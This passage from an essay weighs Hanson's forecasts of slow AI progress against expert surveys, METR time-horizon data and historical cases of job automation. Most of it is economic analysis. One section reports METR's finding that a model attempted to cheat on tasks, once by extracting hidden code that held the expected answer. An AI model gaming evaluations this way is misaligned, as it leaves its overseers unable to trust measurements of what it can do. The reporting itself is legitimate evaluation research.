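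Both sides could be right about different jobs. Suppose 40% of jobs need amounts of computing power spread evenly over 20 powers of ten, and the other 60% need amounts within the next three because they use much of a brain. If computing power grows tenfold every five years, computers take over 0.4% of all jobs a year for a century, then 4% a year for 15 years. No one could predict that tenfold jump in the rate from the first century's record. Hanson's 70 years of steady displacement are therefore good evidence that some jobs vary widely in the computing power they need, but weak evidence about the jobs that machines haven't yet taken over.

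Some forecasters expect such a jump. In June 2023, Alexander's later blog, Astral Codex Ten, described a forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%. If computing power grew tenfold every five years, it would grow about fourfold in that time, so the remaining 80% of jobs would have to fall within that range. If it grew tenfold every year, the range would be a factor of 1,000. A reader of the blog doubted that "100%" could include the plumber who crawls around her loft looking for a slow leak in the water tank, and suspected that the forecaster meant office jobs. Leaving out physical work would make a narrow range easier to believe.

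Any version of the model that considers only hardware leaves out whether anybody can write the software. Quartz cites Hanson's point that artificial intelligence "takes software, not just hardware", and notes that computers have long had the power of a honeybee's brain. In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson doubted that engineers could yet solve all the small, messy problems that insects solve. Measuring each job by the general ability it requires, as Hanson does in the post that Afflictor quotes, would include software. But ability has no natural unit like calculations per second, so it is much harder to say whether the jobs span three powers of ten or thirty.

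Workers may keep their jobs even when there is enough computing power and good software. A reader of *Lognormal Jobs* objected to its example of bank tellers because the number of teller jobs hadn't fallen as banks installed cash machines. The discussion includes the reply "You are right, I should use a different example."

The best evidence for the even spread would be a long record of how many jobs machines had taken each year. In his review of Ford, Hanson relied on that rate being steady, but also said he would like to see a time series of it. In 2019 he was still asking for someone to track the automation of American jobs. If it's too hard to say which jobs people lost to automation in the past, he wrote, there is little hope of predicting which ones they will lose next. That is a fair criticism of Ford, but it also applies to Hanson's claim that the rate has been steady.

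## Whether progress toward human ability has been slow

Hanson based his argument that conventional AI advances slowly on the judgement of people who had worked on it for a long time. He left AI research in 1993. When he went back to a conference of probability specialists in 2012, he guessed that their field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without speeding up. A few others there with twenty years in the field roughly agreed.

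Over the next five years, he put the same question to senior researchers he happened to meet at conferences, a government-funded workshop and private events, and after a talk he gave. The table leaves out constraint satisfaction, where machines had already passed people. The last column assumes that each field continues to progress at its average pace.

| Field | Expert | Year | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
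|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell | 2012 | 5% | None | 380 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan | 2012 | 10% | None | 180 |
| Language | Claire Cardie | 2013 | 20% | Not recorded | 80 |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall | 2013 | Under 1% | Not recorded | Over 1,980 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar | 2014 | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Early human vision | Timothy Meese | 2014 | 5% | Slower | 380 |
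| No particular field | Margaret Boden | 2015 | 5% | Not recorded | 380 |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley | 2015 | 5% | Faster in last 2–3 years | 380 |
| Language | Henry Kautz | 2016 | 10% | Faster in last 5 years | 180 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault | 2016 | 5% | Faster in last 5 years | 380 |
| Explanations people can follow | Thore Husfeldt | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Not recorded | Over 3,980 |

If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in *t* years, the time left at the same pace is

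$$t \times \frac{1-f}{f}$$

At a constant rate, a field that covers 5% of the distance to human ability in twenty years needs 400 years in total and has 380 left, while one that covers 10% needs 200 and has 180 left. Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries comes from this calculation. In *The Age of Em* he treated that as the time for half of the subfields to reach human level, and expected a broadly capable system to take longer because it would need most of them.

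The sample is small and casual. Meese studies early vision in people, so his 5% may describe how well scientists understand human sight rather than how well machines see. Five of the eleven answers in the table are exactly 5%, which could mean that unrelated fields advance at the same pace, or that people say 5% when they mean "a little".

### Why another survey gave 36 years

Machine-learning researchers answered a similar question in a 2016 survey. It asked how long they had worked in their area, and how much of the gap between its abilities when they started and human-level ability at its tasks had closed since then. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) extrapolated both sets of answers linearly to estimate the years left from 2020. The median was 372 years for Hanson's experts, which is exactly what a 5% answer from 2012 implies, and 36 years for the 2016 survey.

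Hanson suggested an explanation by email. He had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and the 2016 survey had asked anyone. AI Impacts then split the answers by experience:

| Who answered | Number of answers | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
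| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |

Experience clearly affects the answers, but it isn't obvious whose to trust. Newcomers may overrate recent work because they haven't seen earlier excitement come to nothing. Or progress may have sped up, in which case the veterans' average includes many slow early years. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said progress in their field was accelerating.

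Acceleration alone could produce a pattern like this. Suppose a field's ability starts at 0.16% of human level and doubles every four years. After twenty years it is at about 5%. A researcher who has been there throughout reports 5% in twenty years, which at a constant rate implies 380 more years to reach human level. A colleague who arrived five years ago has seen a gain of 3 percentage points, which implies 160. Both reports are accurate, but if the doubling continues, the field will reach human level in about 17 years.

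Hanson has a good answer to this example, because he also asked whether progress had sped up. In a field like this one, the second decade would bring more than five times as much progress as the first. Mitchell and Shanahan would surely have noticed that, but they reported no change.

Experience doesn't explain the whole gap either, because even the veterans in the 2016 sample gave 142 years, not 372. There were only eight of them, so some of the remaining difference could be chance. The two surveys also covered different areas of AI. Hanson's included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 sample named. The 2016 sample was limited to machine learning, which was then the fastest-growing part of AI.

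### What a straight line assumes

Extrapolating in a straight line means assuming that the next few centuries will resemble the past twenty years, which included enormous growth in computing. If the computing power available for AI research grew about a thousandfold in that time, 372 more years at the same pace would bring 18.6 more thousandfold increases, multiplying it by about 10^56.

A more careful calculation gives nearly the same answer. If the price of computing falls tenfold every 7.7 years and spending grows with the world economy at 3.5% a year, the largest affordable training run grows by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ operations, so the forecast implies that human-level AI might need well over 10⁷⁰. Ordinary computers couldn't perform that many operations even with the energy from all the sunlight that has ever reached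 the Earth. Evolution produced human brains with no more energy than that, so the forecast must be wrong somewhere.

The most likely mistake is to assume that each remaining 5% of the distance will take equally long. If progress depends on computing power, and each tenfold increase brings a larger visible gain than the last, experts can report tiny fractions until shortly before AI reaches human ability. Hanson suggests that better hardware lets researchers find better algorithms. This fits poorly with the view that computing was never the obstacle and that researchers with unlimited hardware still wouldn't know what to build, which would support the long forecast. The 142-year figure is easier to defend on these grounds, since it implies an increase in computing power of only about 20 powers of ten.

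Hanson has sometimes counted in doublings of the economy instead of years. At today's pace, the economy would double twenty times in three centuries, and he reasoned that if an em economy doubled every month, ten of those doublings would take ten months. By that logic, his estimate of centuries shrinks if the inputs to AI research grow faster than they did before 2012, as they have. At the fivefold yearly growth in training computation given in the International AI Safety Report, a thousandfold increase takes a little over four years instead of twenty. A field that covers 10% of the distance with each thousandfold increase would then need about 39 more years to cover the other 90%, and one that covers 5% would need about 82 years to cover the other 95%. These figures aren't forecasts either, because developers can't multiply their computing by five every year for that long, but they show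 how much the estimate depends on whether one counts years or computing.

### Hanson and his critics

In his review on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander complained that Hanson had passed over published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than fifty years, in favor of informal conversations that suggested it was centuries away. AI Impacts' later result strengthens this complaint. When asked directly, the 2016 respondents gave a median date of 2056, the same year that their fractional-progress estimates imply. So Hanson's estimate of centuries depended on whom he asked and doesn't follow from his method alone.

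Hanson's reply, *Alexander on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), does not answer the point about surveys. He calls the likelihood of his scenario an auxiliary topic on which he claims less expertise. He gave a fuller defence in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He said that experienced researchers have seen many kinds of problem, so they can look at a success such as AlphaGo and list the simplifications that made it possible. He distrusts direct forecasts because people thinking about something distant and abstract tend to neglect messy details and become too confident.

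The 2016 survey gives some support to the idea that people are more optimistic about broad subjects. Answers from respondents who gave their "area" as machine learning as a whole implied human-level ability in 32 years, while answers from those who named a narrow area implied 44. If anything, the order should be reversed, because matching people across the whole field would seem to include matching them in each part of it. But the 12-year difference is far too small to turn an estimate of decades into one of centuries.

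Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016) compares the two approaches and sides with neither, because research on forecasting favours combining several kinds of evidence. The post raises a better objection to Hanson's use of the median field. A slow field can delay overall progress if "field" means a set of tasks, such as vision, but if it means a method, one success can make the others irrelevant. Neural networks were then doing this to genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection. Similarly, knowledge representation could stay 10% of the way to human ability forever without delaying anything if machines no longer need people to design their representations. The post gives Hanson about a 15% chance of being basically right about when conventional AI would arrive.

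In response to the argument that more money would speed up AI research, Hanson said that doubling funding less than doubles progress. Alexander pointed out that the study cited for this was about crops. Bayesian Investor notes that the book also cites a study of all research spending in thirty countries. But even if Hanson is right about funding, progress can still accelerate. If it grows only with the square root of spending, a hundredfold rise in spending would still make research ten times faster.

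Progress may have been accelerating before *The Age of Em* came out in 2016. The futurist J. Storrs Hall dates a speed-up to about ten years earlier, when AI research moved from universities to industry. In another post, Bayesian Investor calls the book's claim that progress has not accelerated one of its weakest, but is unsure whether Hall has shown more than faster adoption. Hypertext, for example, spread very quickly in the early 1990s because internet access let people give away a small program, although the software had hardly become more powerful.

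Hanson's own notes are better evidence of acceleration. All four experts who told him their field had sped up did so between 2014 and 2016, and three of them dated the change to the previous few years. Two others reported a slowdown in 2014 and 2015, so the responses were mixed, but "no noticeable acceleration" was no longer an accurate summary of them.

Hanson later put his median for human-level AI at roughly 2150 and offered to bet that it wouldn't come within thirty years. He made this forecast in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were the latest demonstrations. He wrote that similar demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950, and that one set had persuaded him to leave graduate school for AI in 1983. His median is earlier than his extrapolation from 2012, which runs from 2192 to 2392, but it also covers brain emulations,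 which he thought were a bit more likely than language models to reach human level first. His median for conventional AI alone was presumably later.

### Three fields since 2012

The estimates are now old enough to check. At 5 to 10% every twenty years, AI should have covered only another 3.5 to 7% of the distance to human ability from 2012 to late 2026.

The most impressive demonstration at the 2012 conference was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges looked at 2,247 pairs of a video and a sentence. They found that the sentence was true in 26.7% of the pairs and that it described an event that stood out in the video in only 7.9%. Hanson thought this was good work on a very hard problem, and by the standards of the time it was. General models such as Google's Gemini now take in long videos, describe them in paragraphs and answer questions about them. They make mistakes,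 and measuring the improvement would require the old clips and the old judging rules. Still, it is hard to see how the progress from that program to these models could cover only 7% of the remaining distance toward human ability.

The case against a steady pace is stronger in language. Cardie's 20% was the highest figure Hanson recorded for any field still short of human level. At that pace, language software would by now have covered about a third of the distance it faced in 1993. Peter Norvig, who agreed with her, said in 2014 that speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable but that deeper question answering still had far to go. In 2025, the best model in GDPval matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on tasks that include a lot of reading and writing. Language software shouldn't be able to do that if it still has two-thirds of the distance to cover.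 Kautz's estimate of 10% looks even further off, although he did say that progress had recently sped up.

AI has probably improved just as much at analogical reasoning. Mitchell was known for work on letter puzzles, such as what *z* should become if *a* becomes *ab*. In an informal trial around 2023, an OpenAI model solved nine out of ten such puzzles. It missed this one, answering *zb* where the intended answer was presumably *zy*. Ten puzzles is a very small sample, and the model's training data may have included similar ones. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence of the improvement.

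Dollar's estimate for robotic grasping has not failed in the same way. He thought twenty years of work had covered less than 1% of the distance to human ability, and that progress had sped up somewhat. Even at ten times the old pace, the field would have covered less than another 7% since he spoke in 2014. Robot arms now pick many kinds of packaged goods in warehouses, which may well be more progress than that. But picking up a box is a small part of what a hand can do, and controlling a simulated hand avoids many of the difficulties of controlling a real one. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't measure manual skill, because both test work done on a computer. Large gains in language are therefore poor evidence that machines can match a roofer's helper at manual work.

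### METR's time horizons

When experts estimate what percentage of the way to human ability AI has come, each must decide what the whole distance is. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, instead measures ability in hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it should complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes an expert two hours.

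Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the procedure. METR times people on a large set of mostly software tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 4-hour tasks. Someone who needs reliable work should therefore look at the 80% horizon, which METR also publishes.

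In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The table combines some of those results with later ones:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
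| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The doubling time was estimated in January at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%, and later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because few of the tasks it was using are that long.

Forecasts from these figures depend on whether progress is counted in hours or in doublings. Suppose human level means being able to do a task that takes a person a working year of 2,000 hours. Between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours, which is 0.8% of the distance in three years. At a constant number of hours per year, the rest would take 373 years. That is almost exactly the median from Hanson's experts, though the match is a coincidence of choosing 2,000 hours.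 Counted in doublings, the same rise is about eight of the fifteen needed, or 54% of the distance, and the remaining seven would take 28 months at four months each.

The 28-month estimate is also unreliable, because it assumes that a trend on software tasks of up to about a day continues to tasks that last a year. The horizon is also based on human tasks, so, like the tally, it misses reductions in cost and gains beyond human ability. Very long tasks are hard to include because timing a person on a month's work takes a month.

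### Cheating, judgement and messy work

Models have also become harder to score. In June, METR (2026) found that the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how its attempts to cheat were scored. METR detected more of these attempts in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success overstates what the model can do, but counting it as a failure may understate it, since Sol might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut.

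By September METR was using more varied tests. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget and assessing a collection of conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

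A plausible reason for the difference is that developers can train a model on programming or mathematics problems by letting it try each one many times and rewarding the attempts that a computer confirms are right. Rewarding a good choice of research question is much harder, because its value may take years to become clear. METR measured its earlier horizons on tasks that suit this training, so those horizons probably exaggerate how fast models are improving at work in general.

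Models do much worse on GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis published on 2 November 2026. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, and an agent may have to search thousands of files. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks. Every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Safety filters held back two of the leading models in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, but they don't explain the zeros in law. Because these results are from a single date, they provide little evidence of how fast scores are rising, and even a low score is compatible with rapid progress from almost nothing.

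Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI's own staff use AI. It finds that the length of the real research tasks AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is the most direct challenge to the idea that METR's time horizons apply to paid work. But the data cover only a few months at one company, and staff choose which tasks to give the AI. If they give a better model messier problems, its success rate can stay flat while its ability rises.

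Other evidence from inside the companies suggests that progress has sped up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi quotes a METR study of Anthropic, which estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI systems helping with the research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic had parts of the study redacted and the speed-up is clearest in models it hasn't released. But even the bottom of that range would mean progress is speeding up, and Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries depends on a constant pace.

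## Whether machine ability decides which roles people keep

Even if AI is approaching human ability faster than Hanson expected, people will not necessarily lose their roles faster. The forecast that slow AI progress protects people's roles assumes that people keep a role until a machine can do it about as well as they can. Many predictions of sudden mass unemployment assume that people lose the role soon after that, but there are clear exceptions to both assumptions.

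### Lift operators

A lift operator used to start and stop the car by hand, bring it level with the floor and work the doors. Engineers replaced the operator with push buttons and with switches that stopped the car at the right height, and passengers took over the rest of the job by pressing the buttons. Because engineers changed the lift, they didn't need a machine that could drive one as a person did.

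Quartz reports that the economist James Bessen studied the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census and found that automation had since eliminated only one, the lift operator. Others disappeared for different reasons, such as boarding-house keepers, who ran out of customers, and telegraph operators, whose technology became obsolete.

This result fits Hanson's view that machines take over work gradually, but it counts only occupations that disappeared completely, so it misses those that shrank to almost nothing. It also depends on what one calls automation. Telegraph operators lost their role to newer machines, but those machines did not take over the task of tapping out Morse code. Switches and a panel of buttons replaced elevator operators, the one occupation that automation did eliminate.

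### Telephone operators

Telephone operators are a much larger and better-documented case. In 1920, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women, and the telephone company AT&T was the country's largest employer. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into sockets on the switchboard. The work became harder as the network grew, because every new subscriber could call all the existing ones. An exchange with 10,000 subscribers had about 50 million possible pairs.

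Telephone operators had to understand what callers said. Mechanical switching removed that need because callers entered the number themselves on a rotary dial, which moved switches at the exchange. A machine that took spoken requests as operators did would have needed speech recognition, which took many more decades to become usable.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, measured what happened to the women. They used AT&T's archives and thousands of local newspaper articles to find out when each city switched to dial telephones. They concentrated on 2,846 cities that had at most 100,000 people in 1920, because cities that small usually converted all their telephones at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had begun converting. Using census records from 1910 to 1940, they compared successive cohorts of young women before and after a city's conversion, with similar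 cities without dial service as a control.

After a conversion, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. The job had made up only about 2% of this group's employment, but because turnover was high, the change may have closed off a starting job for as many as 10% to 15% of the largest cohorts. For example, if a typical operator stayed for two of the ten years from age 16 to 25, five women would pass through each post, so a job with 2% of the group's employment would at some point employ about 10% of the women.

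The women who already worked as operators were harder to follow, because many changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch to find them in the next census, then compared them with other working women of the same age, race, marital status and neighbourhood, and with operators in cities that hadn't converted. Ten years later, the operators in converted cities were less likely to still be operators or to be working at all. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. The Cato Institute's *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, a summary by the same two economists, calls the absolute effects modest, possibly because many women left the job within a few years anyway.

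Women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as those before them. More of them became typists and secretaries, and more worked in food service, which paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that young women's wages had fallen significantly overall. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that hadn't previously employed secretaries. The adjustment was less successful in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had weakened demand.

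Operators lost their role to a machine with very little ability, but the next cohort could find other work because no machine in the 1930s could take dictation or wait at tables. A similar cohort would have fewer alternatives now, since language models can already do a good deal of a secretary's work. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that telephone switching directly affected a small share of all employment compared with the share that AI might affect.

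People can keep a role for decades after a machine is able to do it. Inventors had mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 or phase out its last switchboard operators until 1978, according to Conversable Economist's *Telephone Operators the Elimination of a Job* (2024). Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay to how nearly everything else in AT&T's business had developed around the operators. The company had to adapt both itself and the machines before they worked together. Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets. The change took six decades nationwide, though a single town could lose most of its operator jobs almost at once.

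### Companies without people

Lift passengers and telephone callers remained customers after machines replaced the operators. In his review of *The Age of Em* on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagined an economy that loses its human customers too.

He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. The company replaces its staff with robots and algorithms because doing so raises profits. Then an automated bank replaces the shareholders, and the batteries go into lorries that carry materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing while serving nobody.

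Readers doubted that an economy could run without human customers, and Alexander partly agreed. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) reduces the idea to two companies, one that makes mining robots out of steel and another that uses the robots to produce steel. They could trade forever without a human customer, but he saw no reason anyone would build such a loop on purpose. The first companies have to sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and people ultimately own the shares. He thought people could drop out only by accident, for example through a long chain of suppliers in which each serves the next slightly imperfectly. If each of a hundred links preserved 99% of the original purpose, only about 37% would survive.

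Alexander didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligent AI would emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. He offered it as the likely result of Hanson's other assumptions if human-like ems were not an important part of the workforce.

Hanson thought human-like minds would last longer than that. In his reply on Overcoming Bias, he argued that breaks, wandering thoughts and friendships help people do good work, so a competitive economy would adapt these habits instead of discarding them. This is a reasonable argument that human-like ems would last, but it gives little reason to expect people to keep their roles, because an em could have the same habits and run a thousand times faster than the person it came from.

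The battery company needs very capable machines to replace its chief executive, but a machine needs no ability to replace the mother as a customer. She is a customer because she has money, and most people have money because they or someone in their family works.

### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds a broader argument on this link between work and influence. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product and pay for labour about 60%. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments pay attention to citizens partly because they need their work and taxes. If machines did the work, these incentives would weaken even if nobody intended it. A state that raised most of its money by taxing AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens, and companies that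 profited from replacing people could spend some of those profits on changing laws and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for people staying prosperous while controlling a shrinking part of the economy. This could be hard to notice. If people's total income grew by 2% a year while the economy grew by 10%, after fifty years they would be 2.7 times as rich, but their share of all income would have fallen from 100% to 2.3%. Under what the paper calls "absolute disempowerment", people would struggle to afford necessities because machines had outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

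Kulveit and colleagues make a good argument against assuming that slow change is safe. Their argument is weaker against the idea that people keep their roles until machines are good enough, because they expect "more competitive machine alternatives" to be the main cause of the change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted AI progress as an assumption they share.

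However, two of the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe, regulation and expectation, don't require better machines. An employer who pays a worker $20 an hour plus $3 in social contributions will save money by switching to software that does exactly the same work for $22. Without the contributions, the worker would cost less than the software. And if students and employers think a machine will soon take over a job, they have less reason to invest in training for it, so the role can shrink before the machine exists.

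### Whether it helps to call these cases AI

Someone defending the task definition could argue that lift controls and telephone switches were an early form of AI because they took over tasks that only people had done. This would stretch Hanson's wording, which is about computers.

But estimates of progress in language or vision don't include improvements to lifts, so slow progress in those fields doesn't mean that AI in this wider sense will take over roles slowly. Whether or not automatic lifts are called AI, engineers eliminated the operator's job mainly by reducing the ability it required.

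The label is even less useful for the battery company's customer. Nobody pays her to buy a car, so a count of paid tasks doesn't include what she does. Calling an automated buyer "AI" would make it true by definition that people lose their roles only to AI, but it wouldn't help anyone predict when that might happen.

### Radiologists, translators and programmers

People can also keep a role after machines have become good at its central task. The number of working radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, has grown since Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted about a decade ago that they would be all but extinct within five years. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan paraphrases that prediction in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture to machine-learning researchers. He says that radiologists are adopting AI enthusiastically,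 and that their number has grown partly because people want more of a service when it becomes faster and cheaper.

Bessen made a similar point about weaving. According to Quartz, machines let each weaver make far more cloth during the Industrial Revolution, so the price fell, demand grew, and factories hired more weavers to meet it. Automating a whole job has to reduce employment in it, but automating part of a job may not.

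Suppose radiologists spend 60% of their time reading scans and the rest talking to other doctors, seeing patients and carrying out procedures. If software halves the reading time, each case takes 70% as long as before, and hospitals will need just as many radiologists if the number of cases rises by 43%. If software does all the reading, the number of cases has to rise to two and a half times its old level. A large enough increase in demand can therefore save jobs, but the increase has to be much larger when machines take over more of the work.

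Growth in radiology shows that a forecast about scan-reading software is not enough to predict what will happen to radiologists. The growth doesn't prove that AI created the extra demand, since an ageing population needs more scans anyway.

Translation is a more surprising case because the task that machines have learned makes up more of the job. Narayanan says that AI translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has been roughly stable and is projected to change little over the next decade. He thinks this is partly because the amount of text people could want translated is practically endless. But the number of translators doesn't show what they earn. The same number of people could now be correcting machine translations at a lower rate per page.

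Narayanan divides software engineers' work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that somebody can take responsibility for. Coding agents speed up the second part, which was perhaps a third of the job before they arrived. If that third took no time, an engineer would be only one and a half times as productive. The other two-thirds are the bottleneck, and Narayanan thinks they may be growing, because more code requires more decisions and more testing.

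Connecting calls was nearly a telephone operator's whole job, so she had much less other work to fall back on. Whether people keep a role may therefore depend less on how well a machine does the central task than on what else the job includes.

### Why adoption can take decades

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor have a general explanation for why people keep roles that machines seem able to do. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it will change the economy through the same stages as earlier technologies, from invention to reorganised workplaces. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they compare it with the Industrial Revolution.

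The last stage is the slowest. When factories first used electricity, their owners replaced the central steam engine and left everything else in place, which brought little benefit. Over the next forty years they learned to send power wherever they needed it and to lay out the factory around an assembly line. This also required changes in training, hiring and labour law.

Narayanan also thinks that accuracy on tests hides a practical problem. An agent that is 70% accurate might get the same 70 tasks in every hundred right each time, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. An employer can safely give the first agent the 70 tasks it does well, but somebody has to check everything the second one does. His research group tested models released over about two years on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability, which includes this kind of consistency, rose by only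 five or ten percentage points.

He concludes that no laboratory achievement by an AI company will suddenly put everyone out of work. The remaining obstacles include regulation, unwritten professional knowledge and the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems. He also expects organisations to overcome these gradually, even if the models stop improving. On his account, AI could keep changing or taking over people's roles for decades without any further rise in machine ability, so slow research alone may not protect the people in those roles.

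In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But the blogger objects that gradual effects don't show that the technology is normal, because they may be gradual only at first.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that adoption could speed up because companies that insist on careful human oversight may lose business to competitors that hand more decisions to AI. The comparison with electricity is also limited, since a coding agent can write much of the software that connects it to a company's records, while an electric motor couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. Narayanan accepts that his framework could fail if AI began improving itself in a way that broke with the past, though he doubts that even this would quickly put people out of work. His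 account seems right about the next few years in most professions, but the forty years that factories took to adjust to electricity are a poor guide to how long adjusting to AI will take.

### Comparative advantage and the price of computing

Even if all these obstacles disappeared and machines could do every kind of work more cheaply than people now do it, economists would still have a reason to think that people could find jobs. David Ricardo showed in the early nineteenth century that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The weaker country does the work where its disadvantage is smallest, which frees the stronger one to do more of what it does best.

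People and computers could divide work in the same way. Suppose an office has invoices to check and reports to write. The computing that replaces an hour of a clerk's work costs $0.50 for invoices and $0.05 for reports, which is very cheap in both cases. But each hour she spends on invoices frees $0.50 worth of computing, enough to write reports that would take her ten hours. As long as computing is scarce, the office can therefore gain by giving her the invoices.

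It has no reason to pay her more than about $0.50 an hour, though, because at a higher wage it could buy the computing instead. She would earn at most $5 for a ten-hour day. If the law set a minimum wage of $10 an hour, she would have no job. Comparative advantage means that hiring her is worthwhile at some wage, but that wage may not be enough to live on.

In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss the same idea using the common comparison of people to ants. A superintelligence might still trade with much weaker creatures, because any task it does itself takes time or computing that it could use for something else.

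### Restrepo's model of wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what this would mean for a whole economy. He defines AGI as knowing how to do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing, and he assumes that the supply of computing keeps growing without limit. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

where *L* is the hours people spend on it, *Q* is the computing that machines use, and *α* is the computing needed to replace one hour of a person's work. The formula covers physical work as well if one includes the energy that machines need.

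Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless there is more and more of it, or its value rises without limit. His likely examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing even if the amount of that work stays fixed. He suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps the work of academic economists as examples.

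In Restrepo's model, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. This is because the supply of human work is fixed while computing keeps growing. If only people grew food, for example, food would hold back the rest of the economy, and its price would rise until using machines became profitable. This result is consistent with Ricardo's theory, which doesn't require both sides to specialise completely.

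In the simplest case, all work is a bottleneck and all workers have the same skill. Once machines do some of everything, total output is

$$Y = A(Q + CH)$$

where *Q* is now all the computing in the economy, *A* is what a unit of it produces, *H* is the total hours people work, and *C* is the computing needed to replace one of those hours. People do whichever work takes the most computing to replace, and their hourly wage is *A* times *C*. If *A* is $0.05 and *C* is 10 units, the wage is $0.50. The table shows what happens to 100 hours of human work as computing grows, with all amounts in constant prices:

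| Units of computing | Total output | Hourly wage | Total wages | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 | $0.50 | $50 | 50% |
| 9,000 | $500 | $0.50 | $50 | 10% |
| 99,000 | $5,000 | $0.50 | $50 | 1% |
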